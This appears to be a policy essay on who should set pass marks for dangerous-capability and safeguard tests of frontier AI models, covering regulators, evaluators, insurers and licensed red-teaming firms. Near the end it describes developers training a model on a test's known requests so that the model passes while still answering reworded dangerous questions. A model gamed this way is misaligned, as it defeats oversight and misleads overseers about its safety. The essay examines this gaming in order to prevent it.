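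The document tells evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they start and to explain why their questions measure it. They should score every model by the same rules, though they may prompt each one differently to get its best performance. If a language model does the scoring, people should check a sample of its scores. Evaluators should also repeat each question, keep complete logs and report the uncertainty in their results.

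This would settle many arguments about method, but not about what score is too dangerous. The document does not cover interpreting results, designing new tests, testing agents or attacking safeguards. It also leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. A red-teaming firm could use its advice on scoring and records, but would need another source for the pass mark.

### Who runs the test?

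An organisation can help write a test and still have little control over the verdict. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and the three joint tests that the government institutes have published. It distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, money and model access needed to run it. Within design, it separates contributing tasks from setting the framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm and how to score it.

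Singapore and Britain led a joint test of AI agents in July 2025. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institutes ran them and scored them with their own tools, although the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The records do not show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. National income does not fully explain this division of work, because Canada also has no documented role in running models.

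Among the African projects, evaluators who had authority only over design were never more than partially independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. The sample is also small.

Their distinction is still useful for red-teaming. If an outside biologist writes excellent questions but the developer runs them and decides which answers count as harmful, the developer still controls most of the criterion. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint tests get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

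### Legislatures and regulators

A decision about how much risk to tolerate affects people who will never use the model. Hadfield and Clark therefore want governments to make the trade-off between a technology's benefits and its dangers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar case, pointing out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft may fly and that drug companies do not have the final say on whether their trials succeeded. It supports the FRONTIER Act, which would create licensed independent verification organisations.

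The comparison with aviation and drug regulation is a fair argument against letting companies judge themselves. It is less helpful for deciding what the rules should be, because those regulators have decades of data on accidents and side effects. AI regulators have much less evidence and often know less than the companies they oversee.

Governments can partly make up for this by recruiting advisers. The EU set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts under the AI Act on 1 June, according to TNW (2026). Officials could also decide how much risk people should bear and leave the test methods to specialists.

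A government may choose badly, setting a loose limit to protect a national champion or an impossibly strict one after a frightening accident. But citizens can see who made the choice and vote for someone else, which they can't do if a private committee makes it.

### Insurers

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should have to buy liability insurance instead of choosing their own auditors. An insurer would have its own money at risk, so it could charge more for a dangerous model and lower the price when the developer made the model safer.

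Letting insurers set the criteria works best for losses that are common enough to price and small enough for an insurer to cover in full. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected annual loss to society is $100 million, but the insurer's share is only $1 million. An insurer that set the criteria to protect itself would ignore 99% of the expected loss.

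Supporters could answer that governments can require higher cover. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buying AI services require frontier developers to carry explicit cover for AI risks. They also urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests about exclusions, the clauses that remove certain losses from a policy. Insurers have less reason to study AI losses if they may exclude them from ordinary policies. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such cover.

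An insurer's standard could serve as a safety criterion only if it stated how much risk of failure the insurer accepts and how to measure that risk. A list of required security controls can help an insurer set a price without stating either. Even if the insurer set a precise limit, someone else would have to set the criteria for losses above the policy's maximum.

### Which tests should each organisation develop?

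Different organizations may be best suited to develop different tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) starts from four arrangements. A government institute can develop an evaluation itself, develop it jointly with hired experts, or fund others to do it independently. AI companies can also develop their own.

The paper's abstract refers to nine criteria for choosing among these arrangements, but the section that explains them lists eight, which are shown in the table. The first four concern the risk, and the other four concern the method.

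| Criterion | Question | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | How rare are the necessary skills? | Favours whoever has the specialists |
| Sensitive information | Does the work need classified data? | Favours government |
| Urgency | Could harm come soon, before a good test exists? | Favours the fastest organisation |
| Incentives to prevent harm | Whose interests match the public's? | Favours government when private groups have conflicts |
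| Model access | Do the test's authors need to retrain the model or see inside it? | Favours developers, or outsiders with deep access |
| Cost | How much will data, experts and computing cost? | Rules out groups that cannot afford it |
| Expertise in the method | Does the test need special technical skill? | Favours experienced technical teams |
| Ease of verification | Could a public body tell whether the finished test works? | Makes it safer to rely on private groups |

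An appendix also considers how uncertain the risk is and how far the methods have been standardised.

Thurnherr and colleagues first identify which organisations are capable of developing the test, then look among them for one that can work quickly and is independent enough for the seriousness of the risk. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a defective test, and how long that would take.

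One of their three examples is a test that uses deep access to a model to check whether it could give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. They assign this test to government institutes because it may require classified information and the possible harm is very large.

Another is a study of whether a model helps people apply unclassified information about biological weapons. This takes scarce biological expertise but little access to the model. They recommend that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for attacks that use only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs to check whether it will assist with hacking.

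These results are sensible, and the question about verification is especially good because a company's conflict of interest matters less if an outsider can quickly tell that its test is bad. But two officials could use the same criteria and disagree, because the criteria have no fixed weights. The authors say the framework is not detailed enough to settle every decision. They include staff from Apollo Research and SecureBio, organisations that could benefit from more public funding for outside evaluators.

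A larger problem is that Thurnherr and colleagues treat writing assessment criteria as one possible part of developing an evaluation. Their framework is better for deciding who should write tests than for deciding who should set the pass mark. A virologist may be the best person to write questions about viruses, but that does not entitle her to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

### How regulatory markets would work

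Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University and the Vector Institute, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, separate those two jobs. Anthropic would itself have to buy services under their plan. They first circulated the idea in 2019, and a law journal published the current version in 2026. In 2024, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also called for a market in AI testing companies.

Their proposal has five parts:

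- The government sets an outcome, either as a number or as a principle.
- Private firms apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it.
- Each developer must hire a licensed firm, but can choose which one and can switch.
- The firm sets requirements for the developer, checks whether it meets them, and may have the power to fine it.
- The government monitors the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke a firm's licence.

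The licensed firms are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency while all achieving the same public goal. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investors and engineers to safety testing. A firm could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer might satisfy several governments through one firm even if those governments set different limits.

One proposal uses biological weapons as its example for red-teaming. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm. A group of experts would then license firms whose work gives "high confidence" that attackers cannot use a model to make listed toxins more easily. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means, review the firms often at first, and add more exact measures as they learned.

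This plan allows specialists to improve their tests without letting developers define success. But if the government offers only a broad principle, the expert group effectively decides how much risk is tolerable. Elected officials would need to give the group a clearer limit or openly approve the one it chose.

### Would the firms compete on leniency?

Firms can compete on leniency if the government cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one. For self-driving cars, officials could compare accident rates among the manufacturers that each firm oversees. Attacks with biological weapons are too rare for such a comparison. A developer could therefore move to the firm with the easiest test, and the licence would not prevent this.

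Hadfield and Clark warn that private regulators could help AI companies cheat on the government's goals, and cite two failures of oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator did too little to supervise the checks it had delegated.

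They answer that a government could watch five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, and that rival regulators might report one another. The first advantage largely disappears for frontier models, because few companies develop them. They also acknowledge that two or three companies would struggle to support a competitive market of regulators. Losing one of so few clients could ruin a regulator.

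Officials would therefore have to repeat some of the tests. Suppose the limit allows attacks to succeed in 0.05% of attempts, but a lenient firm approves a model with a true success rate of 0.5%. Officials make 600 independent attempts and open an investigation if at least two succeed. They will catch the bad approval about 80% of the time, and will wrongly investigate a model exactly at the limit about 4% of the time.

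That may still not be enough to deter the firm. If the firm gains a contract worth $3 million in profit by being lenient, and losing its licence would cost it $10 million, officials need more than a 30% chance of catching it to make leniency unprofitable. A repeat test catches the problem only 80% of the time, so occasional inspections would not be enough and officials would have to retest more than 37.5% of the firm's approvals.

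Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, use game theory to study how a government could pay private regulators to check AI companies carefully. In their model, AI companies see how much effort a regulator makes and then decide whether to behave safely. Careful checking costs the regulator 1 unit. Under one scheme, the government pays the regulator a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company it catches. Under the other, the government pays 1.2 units in advance and takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company.

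The bounty fails because careful checking deters the unsafe behaviour it is meant to catch. A careful regulator therefore finds nothing, gets no bounty and loses 1 unit, while a lazy one breaks even. Under the second scheme, a careful regulator keeps its payment and makes 0.2 units, while a lazy one has to return its payment when its client behaves unsafely.

The model assigns companies to regulators, so companies cannot shop for a lenient one. If they could, careful checking could also lose a firm fees. By the same arithmetic, if it lost 2 units, the government would have to pay more than 3 units to make careful checking worthwhile. The government would also need to discover the failures that the firm had missed.

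Assigning firms to developers would reduce the pressure on firms to be lenient but remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. Officials could preserve some competition by giving every licensed firm models with hidden weaknesses and assigning more work to the firms that found the most. Firms would then compete on quality, with the government choosing the winners.

### How each candidate might set one criterion

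The differences are easiest to see in one criterion, the highest acceptable chance that a determined attacker gets past a safeguard against biological misuse. Suppose the limit is 5% for one attacker who makes 100 attempts. If 20 such attackers try independently in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

A limit of 5% a year for all 20 attackers together would be much stricter, because each attacker could have at most a 0.26% chance of success. If every attempt were independent, testers would need about 117,000 attempts without a success to show this with 95% confidence, compared with about 5,840 for the first limit. Whoever writes the criterion can therefore keep the 5% figure but make the limit much weaker by applying it to each attacker instead of to all of them together.

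The table shows how each candidate might set the limit, judging by its incentives and usual way of working.

| Candidate | Likely limit | What would probably go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A chance per attacker that its present safeguard can meet | It would relax the limit when a new model missed it |
| Consortium | A figure that most members already meet | Members with weak safeguards would hold it down |
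| Evaluators | A figure they can test in the time available | The limit would depend on their budget more than on the possible harm |
| Standards body or government institute | A round number with a precise method | The number might remain after attackers had changed their methods |
| Legislature or regulator | A ban on "unreasonable" risk, or a yearly maximum | Vague words would return the decision to experts; a number chosen in a panic might be impossible to test |
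| Insurer | A risk that the premium would cover | It would give little weight to harm above the policy's maximum |

### A way to divide the work

No single group is well placed to set all the criteria. A public body could decide how much risk is tolerable, a technical body could decide how to measure it, and evaluators could choose the particular tests, using evidence supplied by developers.

In the biological example, a regulator would decide that the chance of any attacker getting dangerous help should stay below 5% a year. It would also say how many legitimate researchers a safeguard may turn away. It would publish its reasons, hear objections, and explain any later change.

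A technical body, such as a government institute, would turn the yearly limit into something testers could measure. It would define what counts as a dangerous answer, explain how to count related attempts, and set rules for checking automatic scorers. Evaluators would then choose the requests and methods of attack, and could pursue weaknesses they had not expected. The developer would supply suitable versions of the model, its own test results, known weaknesses, and records of real attacks.

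Technical choices would need oversight because they can change the amount of risk. If the developer reported only 5 determined attackers a year instead of 20, the permitted chance of success for each would rise from 0.26% to about 1%. Someone outside the company should check the number of attackers, and the regulator should approve the confidence level.

Evaluators would need enough control to run and repeat the tests themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes could negotiate access to models on evaluators' behalf. This would help a small evaluator that could not risk offending a large developer, and would let officials check whether the contract covered the right risks.

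Sometimes the technical body would have to report that nobody could verify the limit. Human experts could not make 117,000 separate attempts, and automated attacks would often resemble one another. The regulator should not then quietly replace its limit with one easier to test. It could accept other evidence, such as records of how quickly the developer suspends suspicious accounts, or restrict access to the model until it had enough evidence. If it decided to accept the extra uncertainty, it should say so.

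This arrangement would be slower than letting a developer decide. The regulator could reduce the delay by setting limits for each kind of harm in advance, so that each new model could be tested without another political debate. It would still need the power to act when a model created a danger that nobody had listed.

### Can developers train for the test?

Any fixed criterion gives developers a target. This is useful if they respond by strengthening the safeguard, but they may only train the model to pass the test. For example, a developer that knows the 500 requests in a test could train its model to refuse all of them. The model would get a perfect score but might still answer the same dangerous questions when they are worded differently.

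The network of government institutes warns that a model may score higher if its training included a test's questions or even their format, and suggests keeping questions or answers private. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can easily score. For example, a firm might measure how often a model refuses, because that is easier than judging whether an answer would help someone in a laboratory.

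The division of work helps because the public limit can stay fixed while the tests change. Evaluators could keep some requests secret, write new ones for each model, and publish old ones after they stop using them. However, a developer may suspect that a secret test is unfair and have no way to prove it. A second evaluator could review the secret requests and settle the dispute without showing them to the developer.

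Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a firm can run every required test and learn little. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors change the scope of their work as they go. They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when those conditions change. If a developer replaced its filter, for instance, it could no longer rely on earlier results, even if it had passed every required test.
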